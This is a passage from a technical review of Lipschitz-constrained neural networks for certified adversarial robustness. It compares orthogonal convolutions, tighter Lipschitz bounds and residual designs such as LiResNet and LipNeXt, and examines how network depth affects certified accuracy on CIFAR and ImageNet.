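Anil and colleagues make the matrices orthonormal by running the Björck algorithm in every forward pass. A close approximation takes around 15 iterations, but they found that two or three were enough for most of training, with 15 or more at the end. Ten iterations took 0.21 seconds for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. After training, one can store the finished matrix and no longer needs to run the algorithm.

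Convolutions are harder because an orthogonal kernel matrix does not generally give them a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains that this happens because neighbouring filter positions share pixels. Dividing the kernel by its width restores the guarantee but allows the gradient to shrink again.

Li and colleagues solve this with block convolution orthogonal parameterisation, or BCOP, which assembles a kernel from smaller orthogonal pieces. At each pixel, the channel values form a vector. Each piece splits this vector into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and moves the other to the next pixel, which preserves the total length. BCOP builds kernels of any size by alternating horizontal and vertical pieces and adding one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels. A 3-by-3 kernel takes four pieces and the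 mixing matrix.

BCOP cannot represent every two-dimensional orthogonal convolution. The set of such convolutions also has many disconnected parts, at least 2(n + 1)² for a 2-by-2 kernel with n channels, or 8,450 for 64 channels. Gradient descent cannot move between these parts, much as it cannot move between signed permutations in L-infinity. Li and colleagues prove that doubling the number of channels puts all the convolutions BCOP can build for n channels in a single connected part, but this requires four times as many parameters.

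Other standard components have to change as well:

- Zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros, allows only 1-by-1 orthogonal kernels. Li and colleagues wrap the image around at its edges instead.
- Batch normalisation can stretch distances, so they leave it out.
- A skip connection that averages a layer's input and output is 1-Lipschitz if the layer is. But two vectors of length 1 have an average of length 1 only if they are equal, so the layer could do no more than add a constant. They use no skip connections.
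- A layer with more outputs than inputs must lose part of some gradients, even if its columns are orthonormal. In these networks this mostly affects the first layer.

A training step of the larger CIFAR-10 network took 0.041 seconds with ordinary convolutions, 0.113 with spectral normalisation and 0.138 with BCOP. Enforcing orthogonality with BCOP therefore made each step take more than three times as long as with no constraint, but only about a fifth longer than with spectral normalisation.

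### Decay at the start of training

Some newer layers avoid the computation needed for exact orthogonality. An almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) divides each column of W by the square root of the sum of its squared length and the absolute values of its inner products with the other columns. This makes the layer 1-Lipschitz without any iteration. If the columns are perpendicular, the inner products are zero and the result is orthogonal. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) derives AOL, spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers from a single matrix condition, and uses the same condition to construct SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which add adjustable weights to the AOL sum.

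Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, calculated what these rescalings do to a signal before training begins. For a ReLU network with random weights and biases, the variance of a layer's values follows the recursion

variance of layer l = (n/2) · (variance of the weights) · (variance of layer l − 1) + (variance of the biases),

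where n is the number of inputs to the layer and the factor 1/2 comes from ReLU. He initialisation cancels the factor n/2 by setting the weight variance to 2/n.

With AOL, that choice has no effect. Ignoring the inner products gives an upper bound on the rescaled weights, in which every column has length 1. In this bound, the squares of the d weights in a column sum to 1, so they average 1/d, however large the original weights were. If the layers are square, each one reduces the variance by at least half. After ten layers, at most 1/1,024 of the variance remains, or about 3% of the signal's size. ReLU also halves the variance after each exactly orthogonal layer.

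The inner products make the actual decay much faster. By a rough calculation, for 500 random columns with 500 entries each, they add up to about 18 times the squared length of a column, so the signal keeps about 16% of its size per layer instead of 71%.

Juston and colleagues conclude that deep networks of this kind always decay to zero at initialisation, but this holds only without biases. With random biases, the recursion under the upper bound settles at twice the bias variance, though the part of the output that depends on the image still fades. Their analysis also assumes plain feedforward layers, whereas the original SLL layer has a skip connection that carries the input past the rescaled weights. The result therefore does not show that SLL networks, as normally built, lose their signal.

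In the follow-up *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) looked for starting weights that would prevent the decay in another design, LDLT layers. In its basic form, the layer turns each singular value s of its free matrix into s/√(1 + s²), which is always below 1 but approaches 1 for large s. A linear layer kept 41% of the variance with standard starting weights and 90% with weights about ten times as large. Over ten layers, those rates would leave about 0.01% and 35% of the variance, before any loss from activations.

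The paper then reports training runs on a particle-physics dataset with different optimisers, starting scales and depths. He initialisation still gave better results than the scale that preserved the signal. One possible reason is that large singular values barely respond to training. By the formula, a small change in s at s = 10 changes the layer's actual singular value by only about a thousandth as much.

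## Would a tighter Lipschitz bound make extra layers pay?

Orthogonal layers and MinMax change the network so that the layerwise bound is closer to its true Lipschitz constant. The alternative is to keep an ordinary ReLU network and compute a tighter bound. If the slack that compounds across layers cancels the benefit of depth, a bound whose slack compounds less should give deeper networks larger certificates. Much tighter bounds exist, but the experiments that train against them change the dataset whenever they change the depth, so they don't show whether a tighter bound makes extra layers useful.

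### Bounding two layers together

The layerwise bound assumes the worst input for each layer separately. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang instead bounded both layers of a two-layer ReLU network jointly. Huster and colleagues call the result the paired-layer bound.

Let s list the states of the ReLU units at a given input, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Without biases, the network computes W₂ · diag(s) · W₁x, where diag(s) is the diagonal matrix with s on its diagonal. The paired-layer bound takes the worst pattern:

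k ≤ max over s of ‖W₂ · diag(s) · W₁‖, with the norm in L-infinity.

For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the four activation patterns give slopes of 0, 1, −1 and 0. The bound is therefore 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant, while the layerwise bound is 2. In the worked example with input (1, 0.4), the L-infinity bound falls from 4 to 2, and the certified radius rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which is the true distance to the boundary.

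In principle, a paired-layer bound can remove the penalty on depth. The bound is 2 for one copy of the tent map, so the product over L copies is 2^L, which equals the true Lipschitz constant. For ten copies, the slack falls from 1,024 to 1.

Huster and colleagues suggest that the method extends to deeper networks, but they tested it only on two layers. On MNIST, penalising the paired-layer bound gave better certificates than penalising the layerwise bound, though they plot the gain without reporting numbers. They also followed the trained network along a line through input space and found an intrinsic variability above 2k, where k is its paired-layer bound. Theorem 1 rules this out for any network with a layerwise bound of k. Training with the tighter bound therefore reached a function that the layerwise bound would have excluded, which may explain the better certificates.

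A network with 500 hidden units has 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to check, so in practice the method computes an upper limit on the maximum. Even the exact maximum can be loose, because it includes patterns that never occur. Huster and colleagues give a function with a true constant of 1 and a paired-layer bound of 2, whose two hidden units are never on together. One function of this kind is

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1),

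which is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 elsewhere. Each unit adds a slope of 1 when it is on, so the impossible pattern with both on gives 2. With different biases, the same weights give ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x). Here both units are on between −1 and 1, and the slope there really is 2. No bound that uses only the weight matrices can be below 2, since it has to hold for both functions.

For functions that turn often, the paired-layer bound is still very loose. In a network with one input, the bound equals the larger of two sums, one over the units that add positive slope and one over those that add negative slope. The zigzag with n turns has slope changes totalling 2n in absolute value, so the larger sum is at least n, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

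### Linking all the layers

LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and four co-authors published in 2019, analyses all the layers of a network together, whatever its depth. For any two inputs to the network, let v be the difference between the two values entering a ReLU unit and z the difference between the two values leaving it. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so z lies between 0 and v, which means that z(v − z) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative number, adds the results, and looks for the multipliers that prove the smallest Lipschitz bound in L2.

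The proof for |x| fits on one line. If the inputs differ by d, then v₁ = d and v₂ = −d, and the outputs differ by z₁ + z₂. With both multipliers equal to 2,

(z₁ + z₂)² = d² − (z₁ − z₂ − d)² − 2z₁(d − z₁) − 2z₂(−d − z₂).

None of the subtracted terms can be negative, so the outputs differ by at most |d|, and the bound is 1.

In a larger network, the corresponding condition is that a matrix with a row for every input and hidden unit has no negative eigenvalues. Optimising under such a condition is called semidefinite programming. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) reports that the computation grows with the cube of the number of hidden units, so doubling the units multiplies it by eight. In its comparison on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, a reformulation of LipSDP needed 60 gigabytes of memory, while a method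 based on the layerwise bound needed 0.5.

ECLipsE (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) reduces this computation by using the fact that each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. It goes through the network from the first layer to the last, solving a small problem involving two consecutive weight matrices at each step and passing the result to the next step in a "messenger matrix". The computation grows only linearly with depth, but the bound can be looser than LipSDP's because the method fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches most of the later layers.

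A cheaper approach comes from Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. They split ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, ReLU(a) = a/2 + |a|/2. The linear part allows the matrices to be multiplied before taking the norm, so that their entries can cancel. For two layers, the bound is

½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

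For |x|, the product W₂W₁ is zero and the bound is again 1. For three layers, it is

¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

For a network of n layers, the bound averages 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, one for each way of cutting the network into blocks of consecutive layers. The largest term is the layerwise bound, so the average can never exceed it and can be smaller by at most a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 2 for two layers and 64 for seven. The possible improvement therefore grows with depth, but the bound tightens only if the trained network's matrices cancel when multiplied.

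Fazlyab and colleagues calculated both bounds for networks trained with their method. The figures below are bounds on the difference between two class scores, calculated as √2 times the bound for the whole network.

| Dataset | Layers | Layerwise bound | Improved bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 140 | 23 | 6.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 2,057 | 60 | 34 |

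The deepest network has by far the largest ratio, but it also has wider layers and was trained on a different dataset. Training also directly rewarded keeping the improved bound low, but not the layerwise bound. On MNIST, directly bounding each pair of class scores reduced the improved bound further, from 420 to 64 on average. That gain is about as large as the one from linking the layers, and it is available at any depth.

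### Bounds that hold only near one image

All of these bounds hold over the whole input space. A local Lipschitz bound holds only in a region around one input, where many ReLU units cannot change state. It can therefore depend on the biases, unlike the global bounds.

The function f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) shows the benefit of a tighter bound. At x = 3 the score is 2, so a global bound of 2 certifies a radius of 1. Between x = 1 and x = 5, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the local Lipschitz constant is 1. This certifies a radius of 2, which is exactly the distance to x = 1, where the score reaches zero.

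Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, add this information to ECLipsE one layer at a time. They first bound how fast each unit's input can change. Multiplying this bound by the radius of the region gives the range of values the unit can receive. The unit's slope is exactly 1 if that range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. They prove that narrowing the permitted slopes never worsens the LipSDP bound. When every unit in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear in that region, so its matrix can be merged with the next layer's.

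One study compared methods on random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 units per layer, over a ball of radius 1 in a five-dimensional input space. It reports local bounds well below the global ones. The local bounds approach the true slope at the centre as the region shrinks. But results from random networks with five inputs are weak evidence about certificates for trained image classifiers.

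A local Lipschitz bound for a ball of radius r can certify a radius of at most r, however small the bound is. As the ball grows, more units can switch and the bound rises towards the global bound. A local bound also needs a new calculation for every image.

### Training against a tighter bound

Applying a tighter bound after training can certify more images without changing the network, whereas training against the bound changes which functions the network can learn. The two effects can differ greatly in size. For the MNIST network of Fazlyab and colleagues, the layerwise bound certifies barely 1% of test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, while the improved bound certifies 63.4%. This difference overstates the benefit of the improved bound, because training against the layerwise bound would have kept it small. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson trained a network this way in 2021 with a method called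 GloRo, and it reached 50.1%.

A tighter bound helps less when a network already has little slack. After Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues' MNIST network had an estimated slack of 1.42, so a perfectly tight global bound would enlarge its certificates by at most about 42%.

Fazlyab and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards larger certified radii, up to a cap, on correctly classified images. They compare their results with GloRo and with the local-bound training of Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021). Huang's group also used a version of ReLU that becomes flat above a threshold, so that more units have a fixed slope near an image. The table gives CRA, using the best version of Huang's method in each case.

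| Dataset and L2 radius | Layers | Layerwise bound (GloRo) | Local bound (Huang) | Improved global bound (Fazlyab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 7 | 50.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 8 | 58.4% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 10 | 22.4% | 23.4% | 18.0% |

The tighter bounds' advantage over the layerwise bound did not grow with depth. For the improved global bound, it fell from 13.3 points to 5.8 and then became a deficit of 4.4. For local bounds, it fell from 5.7 points to 2.3 and then 1.0. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, local bounds did better than GloRo only with MinMax, and did worse without it. But each depth was tested on a different dataset, and the methods also use different losses, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of depth.

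TinyImageNet's 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, and bounding each pair through the whole network took too much computation. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore used the ordinary norm for the last layer. Their network's clean accuracy was only 24.0%, compared with 35.5% for GloRo, so the regularisation may have been too strong.

Networks with a tighter bound were still hard to train. On CIFAR-10, reducing the weight of the robustness term from 15 to 5 raised clean accuracy from 74.8% to 82.9%, but CRA fell from 64.2% to zero. The networks also needed a short period of ordinary training first. Without it, they trained poorly or not at all, but in some settings a long period prevented robust training from working.

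The eight-layer ReLU network had a slightly higher CRA on CIFAR-10 than a much larger 27-layer SLL network, which reached 62.6%. In this comparison, the tighter bound helped more than the extra layers of a different design.

Ul Abdeen and colleagues tried to make semidefinite training practical for large networks. Their first method alternates between updating the weights and solving a semidefinite program for the whole network. On MNIST, it gave a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 140.6 and 96.5% for ordinary training. Their faster method splits the program into one condition per layer, which removes the links between layers that made LipSDP tighter. The smallest number that satisfies each condition is the square of that layer's spectral norm, so multiplying the layers' results gives the layerwise bound again. For |x|, that bound is 2, compared with 1 from LipSDP.

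The faster method still produced networks with smaller bounds than GloRo's, by factors of 1.7 for a three-layer network on MNIST, 2.6 for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for an 18-layer network on ImageNet. The dataset again changed along with the depth. The paper reports no CRA, so it is unclear whether the smaller bounds enlarged the certificates.

### When the layerwise bound is already tight

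A tighter bound may improve almost nothing in a network with orthogonal layers. If every matrix is square and orthogonal, any product of them also has a spectral norm of 1, so every term in Fazlyab's average is 1 and the improved bound equals the layerwise bound. With sorting activations, a trained network can reach a slope close to 1, as Anil and colleagues' GroupSort network did.

Layers that reduce the width are an exception. Luo and colleagues point out that a matrix with orthonormal rows and more inputs than outputs has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 but sends some directions to zero. If an earlier layer's output lies partly in those directions, the combined constant can be below 1, and a bound that links the layers could reflect this.

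If a network preserves the gradient's length at every input, its Lipschitz constant is the same in every region, so local bounds do not help. A tighter Lipschitz bound may therefore do little for Li and colleagues' orthogonal MNIST network, which withstood an attack on far more images than could be certified. Closing that gap might require a certificate that bounds the scores directly, as interval bounds do.

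### Errors that make the bound too small

Both the layerwise bound and Fazlyab's improved version rely on spectral norms, which the power method underestimates if it stops early. The method starts with a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by W's transpose, and returns the factor by which W stretches the resulting vector.

These errors multiply with depth. If each norm in a 32-layer network is 1% larger than its estimate, the true product is about 1.37 times the computed one (1.01³²). Every certified radius is then about 37% too large, so a reported radius of 0.14 should be about 0.10.

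The error can be larger when many singular values lie just below the largest. For a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 499 of 0.9, ten power iterations from a random start typically give an estimate of about 0.91 for the largest. The certificates might still be true if the network's Lipschitz bound has a lot of slack, but a nearly tight bound has too little to absorb such an error.

Fazlyab and colleagues carry each vector over from one training step to the next, so that a few iterations per step add up while the weights change slowly. Raising the number of iterations per step from one to ten increased CRA on MNIST from 57.9% to 62.0%, but made little difference on CIFAR-10. The final certificate requires either running the iteration until it converges or using a method that approaches the norm from above.

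The faster method of ul Abdeen and colleagues carries a similar risk. It checks each layer's condition only in a small random subspace, and the authors claim that the bound holds with high probability, which is weaker than a proof. Suppose a layer with 500 inputs has one singular value of 10 and the rest equal to 1. In a random ten-dimensional subspace, the layer typically stretches vectors by at most about 1.7, so the check can greatly underestimate the layer's true norm of 10.

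Semidefinite solvers also have limited precision, so they can return multipliers that violate the required condition. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore check the condition after each layer and switch to a simpler formula if it fails.

Rounding is usually a smaller problem. In single precision, the worst-case error in adding 500 products is about 0.003% of the sum of their absolute values. Over 32 layers this compounds to roughly 0.1%, provided the products do not mostly cancel. They do in Murray's network, which has very large, cancelling biases.

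## Which architectures gain from depth, and where do the gains stop?

The experiments with tighter bounds changed the dataset along with the depth, but other experiments have varied depth while keeping the dataset and the L2 radius fixed. In these, plain orthogonal convolutional networks stop improving by 20 layers and then get worse. Residual networks with a tight bound improve up to about 30 blocks, but by less than two points of CRA. In networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, depth adds several points, though widening the layers adds more.

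### Orthogonal convolutions with 5 to 40 layers

Li and colleagues used BCOP, their method for building orthogonal convolutions, in networks of up to seven layers. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduced a faster method, SOC, and compared it with BCOP in networks of up to 40 layers.

SOC starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, which is a matrix whose transpose is its own negative. The exponential of such a matrix,

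exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

is always orthogonal. For example, if A has rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0), then exp(A) rotates the plane by the angle θ. To make a convolution skew-symmetric, Singla and Feizi flip its filter horizontally and vertically, swap the input and output channels, and subtract the result from the original filter. The layer then applies the new filter repeatedly and adds up the outputs with the weights in the series.

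A computer can sum only finitely many terms of the series, so Singla and Feizi use 6 in training and 12 in evaluation. No filter in their trained networks had a norm above 1.8, so with 12 terms the error is at most 1.8¹²/12!, or about 0.0000024. Over 40 layers, this error can raise the Lipschitz constant above 1 by only about 0.01%.

The test networks have five stages, and each stage ends by halving the image's resolution. Deeper versions add the same number of convolutions to every stage. All the networks use MinMax activations and lack skip connections. The table gives CRA at a radius of 36/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

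| Convolutional layers | BCOP, CIFAR-10 | SOC, CIFAR-10 | BCOP, CIFAR-100 | SOC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 27.8% |
| 10 | 58.5% | 60.8% | 27.8% | 29.4% |
| 15 | 57.4% | 61.3% | 26.2% | 28.8% |
| 20 | 52.1% | 61.9% | 22.5% | 29.2% |
| 30 | 43.4% | 59.0% | 14.0% | 28.7% |
| 40 | 38.9% | 54.4% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

On CIFAR-10, SOC gained 2.8 points between 5 and 20 layers, then lost 7.6 between 20 and 40. On CIFAR-100, it gained 1.6 points by 10 layers and then declined gradually. BCOP gained almost nothing from depth on either dataset, and its deepest networks did far worse than its shallowest.

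Both methods are designed to preserve the gradient norm, so attenuation is unlikely to explain the difference between them. In principle, a deeper BCOP network could match a shallower one if its extra convolutions were the identity. Yet when depth increased from 10 to 40 layers on CIFAR-10, CRA fell by almost 20 points and clean accuracy by 14. Singla and Feizi give no training accuracies, so overfitting remains possible, but poor optimisation seems more likely because such networks are hard to fit even to their training data.

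SOC layers generally cannot become the identity, because Singla and Feizi rescale every filter to a fixed size before taking the exponential. Each added layer therefore has to rotate some part of its input, even when the rotation doesn't help.

A more flexible activation recovers some of the CRA lost at greater depth. MinMax folds the plane of each pair of values (a, b) along the line a = b. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) replaces it with a Householder activation, where the angle of the line is learned for each pair of channels. This raised CRA on CIFAR-10 from 54.4% to 58.1% at 40 layers but made almost no difference at 20, so it removed about half of the decline without moving the peak to a greater depth. With MinMax, 20 layers were also best at the larger radii of 72/255 and 108/255. Adding a loss term that rewards larger certificates raised CRA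 at 108/255 by another four to five points at every depth, but the best networks still had 15 or 20 layers.

Deeper networks also took longer to train. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 31 seconds with 5 SOC layers and 145 seconds with 40, partly because each layer applies its filter several times. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) reduced the training time by showing that the gradient for a layer's weights can be computed with only one convolution, however many the forward pass uses.

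Singla and Feizi also put both kinds of convolution into standard residual networks and trained them for ordinary accuracy, without reporting certificates. In these networks, BCOP's CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 92.4% with 18 layers to 93.8% with 34. They suggest that skip connections let the gradient flow more freely than a plain stack of convolutions does. Certified networks would need to gain this benefit without a loose bound.

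### Residual blocks that stay 1-Lipschitz

If the layers inside a residual block have a combined bound of k, adding the skip connection gives a bound of 1 + k. Convex potential layers (CPL), which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoid this by tying the block's two weight matrices together:

x − (2/‖A‖²) · Aᵀ · ReLU(Ax + b).

This is the strongest version, with τ = 2, of the blocks that Murari and colleagues analysed. Its bound follows from the slope of the block at any input, which is the matrix

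I − 2 · AᵀDA/‖A‖²,

where D is diagonal, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of AᵀDA/‖A‖² lie between 0 and 1, so those of the slope lie between −1 and 1. Because the slope matrix is symmetric, its spectral norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue, which is at most 1. The block is therefore 1-Lipschitz, however large A is.

By the same calculation, such a block can lose information. It turns an eigenvalue of 0 or 1 into 1 or −1, which preserves length, but turns an eigenvalue of 1/2 into 0, which erases that direction. SLL has the same form but replaces the single factor 1/‖A‖² with a separate factor for each hidden unit, which lets more directions keep their length. According to Hu and colleagues, CPL, SLL and AOL layers are all nearly orthogonal after training.

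The published comparisons of CPL and SLL with SOC are weak evidence about the effect of depth, because the networks also differ in width and training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, Hu and colleagues list certified accuracies of 64.4% for a CPL network and 64.8% for an SLL network, each with 236 million parameters. A 20-layer SOC network with 27 million parameters reached 62.6%. At 108/255, the CPL network reached 33.0%, the SOC network 36.0% and the SLL network 47.1%.

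The skip connection in a CPL or SLL block spans only one hidden layer. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to blocks with several hidden layers. They write the Lipschitz condition for the whole block as one large matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues, much as LipSDP does for a whole network. They then factor this matrix as L · D · Lᵀ, where L is triangular and D is block-diagonal. If every diagonal block of D is positive definite, the condition holds, so one can build the weights block by block instead of solving a semidefinite program.

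Juston and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 tabular datasets. These results suggest that a more flexible block can help, but they don't show whether stacking more such blocks would enlarge certificates on images.

### Making the residual branch linear

*Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) keeps the skip connection but simplifies the branch it bypasses. Its network, LiResNet, uses GloRo, which includes the layerwise bound in the loss instead of constraining each layer, so its training is closer to the 2018 penalty than that of SOC or CPL is.

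The bound 1 + k is loose for an ordinary residual block. The block computes x + g(x), where the branch g contains two or three layers with activations between them. When the input changes, the change in the output is the change in x plus the change in g(x). These two changes add up to the full 1 + k only if they point in the same direction, and in a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular.

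Suppose the change in g is always perpendicular to the change in the input and half as long. By Pythagoras' theorem, the block's true constant is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, but its bound is 1.5. Over 18 such blocks, the bounds multiply to about 1,480, while the network's true constant is at most 7.5. The network's certificates would be at least about 200 times too small.

A LiResNet block uses a single convolution as its branch, with no activation inside:

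x + Conv(x).

This whole block is a convolution whose filter is the branch's filter with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. The power method can therefore estimate the block's norm directly instead of bounding it by 1 + k. MinMax follows each block and supplies the nonlinearity.

A LiResNet block can compute exactly the same functions as an ordinary convolution of the same size, because its skip connection merges into the filter. The two train differently because a LiResNet block approximately copies its input when the branch's weights are near zero, whereas an ordinary convolution with such weights almost erases it. Hu and colleagues also divide the branch by the square root of the number of blocks, which keeps the signal from growing too much in deeper networks.

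The table gives the certified robust accuracy (CRA) of a LiResNet, a plain network and a residual network at a radius of 36/255. All three use the same loss and 256 channels. The plain network replaces each LiResNet block with an ordinary convolution and is otherwise identical. The residual network has two convolutions in each branch, with MinMax between them.

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
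|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6% | 38.0% |

The plain network's decline is unusually clear evidence of an optimisation problem, because the network can represent everything that LiResNet can, under the same kind of bound. It lost almost five points on CIFAR-10 between 6 and 12 blocks and failed to train with 18. An earlier version of the paper, which used a different optimiser and simpler changes to the training images, reported the same pattern. As depth increased, the plain network's CRA on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.6% to 55.0% and the deepest network failed to train, while LiResNet's CRA rose from 63.7% to 64.5%.

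The ordinary residual network trained at every depth but did not gain from it. Its two-layer branches are more expressive than LiResNet's, so the loose bound is the likely reason for its lower CRA. The gap to LiResNet on CIFAR-10 grew only from 5.2 points at 6 blocks to 6.5 points at 18, much less than the compounding in the example might suggest. Training can limit the slack by keeping the branches small, because 1 + k is close to the true constant when k is near zero, but each block can then do little to transform its input.

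Linear residual branches also helped in networks modelled on transformers. Hu and colleagues replaced self-attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, with fixed mixing weights between image positions. Making the remaining residual branches linear then raised CRA from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100. Both versions still had lower CRA than LiResNet.

To see where the gains end, Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets with up to 36 blocks.

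| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 66.3% | 37.8% | 30.3% |
| 18 | 66.6% | 38.0% | 30.6% |
| 24 | 66.8% | 38.2% | 30.7% |
| 30 | 66.9% | 38.4% | 30.6% |
| 36 | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.4% |

Using six times as many blocks raised certified robust accuracy (CRA) by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, CRA peaked at 24 blocks. Much of the improvement came from the first doubling, and the differences beyond 18 blocks are hard to distinguish from noise. For the same 12-block TinyImageNet network, the paper reports a CRA of 30.3% in this series and 30.0% elsewhere. Its main results are averages over several runs, but it does not say whether the depth results are also averaged.

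LiResNet fixed the collapse that plain convolutional networks suffer, while keeping the Lipschitz bound in the loss. Its gains from depth were small but steady, and they stopped at around 30 blocks.

### LipNeXt: orthogonal weights without convolutions

LipNeXt takes its overall layout from LiResNet but returns to layers that are orthogonal by construction. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson designed it to avoid the two main problems with earlier orthogonal networks, which were the computation needed to turn free weights into an orthogonal matrix and the difficulty of making convolutions orthogonal.

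SOC and BCOP store unconstrained or partly constrained weights and build an orthogonal layer from them in every forward pass. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and changes it by manifold optimisation, which means that each step stays within the set of orthogonal matrices. An update has three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to X.
2. Remove the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. What remains corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix, which is scaled by the learning rate to give A.
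3. Replace X with X · exp(A). Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too.

SOC needs many terms of the exponential series because it exponentiates a whole filter. LipNeXt exponentiates only the change made in one training step, A, which is small enough that a few terms suffice. When the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2.

This shortcut stretches some directions by a factor of up to √(1 + θ⁴/4), where θ is the largest angle of the rotation. For θ below 0.05, this factor exceeds 1 by less than one part in a million. But the excess is never negative, so it could accumulate over thousands of steps and push the Lipschitz constant noticeably above 1. The optimiser therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Without this correction, CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

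The orthogonal matrices mix the channels at each image position but do not move information between positions, as convolutions normally do. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution filters each channel separately and wraps around at the image's edges, it preserves all distances only when its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the channel and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign.

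LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. Each block moves a sixteenth of the channels one position up, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left and a sixteenth right, and leaves the other three-quarters in place. A learned orthogonal matrix, applied before the shifts and undone afterwards, determines which combinations of channels move. Without shifts, CRA on CIFAR-10 dropped to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, possibly because the network then lost information about where features had been.

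The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so it preserves the gradient norm. With β = 0.5 and a suitable rotation before and after, it is equivalent to MinMax. Hu and colleagues chose β = 0.75, which gave a CRA of 73.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.7% for MinMax and 72.5% for taking the absolute value of every channel.

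Every block therefore preserves the gradient norm, apart from small numerical errors, and needs no estimate of its Lipschitz constant. This also makes training more efficient. LipNeXt trained stably in a 16-bit number format in which LiResNet sometimes overflowed. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a billion-parameter LipNeXt network took 8.9 minutes per epoch. BRONet, a 2025 network that computes orthogonal convolutions using Fourier transforms, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

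LipNeXt and BRONet reach similar certified accuracy at similar sizes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt reached 71.2% with 64 million parameters and BRONet 70.6% with 68 million. LipNeXt gets its larger lead because it can be scaled up.

### Depth against width

Extra blocks and wider layers both add parameters, so they should be compared by how much certified accuracy each adds for the same number of parameters. In LiResNet, the two were about equal on the CIFAR datasets. From a baseline of 12 blocks and 256 channels, doubling the width, which makes each block's filter four times as large, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points. Tripling the number of blocks raised it by the same amount. On TinyImageNet, doubling the width added 0.6 points and tripling the depth added 0.1.

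LipNeXt allows the same comparison at a much larger scale. Hu and colleagues trained it on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured CRA at a radius of 1. They varied the depth at a fixed width of 2,048 in one series, and the width at a fixed depth of 32 blocks in the other. Since the number of parameters grows with the depth times the square of the width, we can compare the two series by parameter count.

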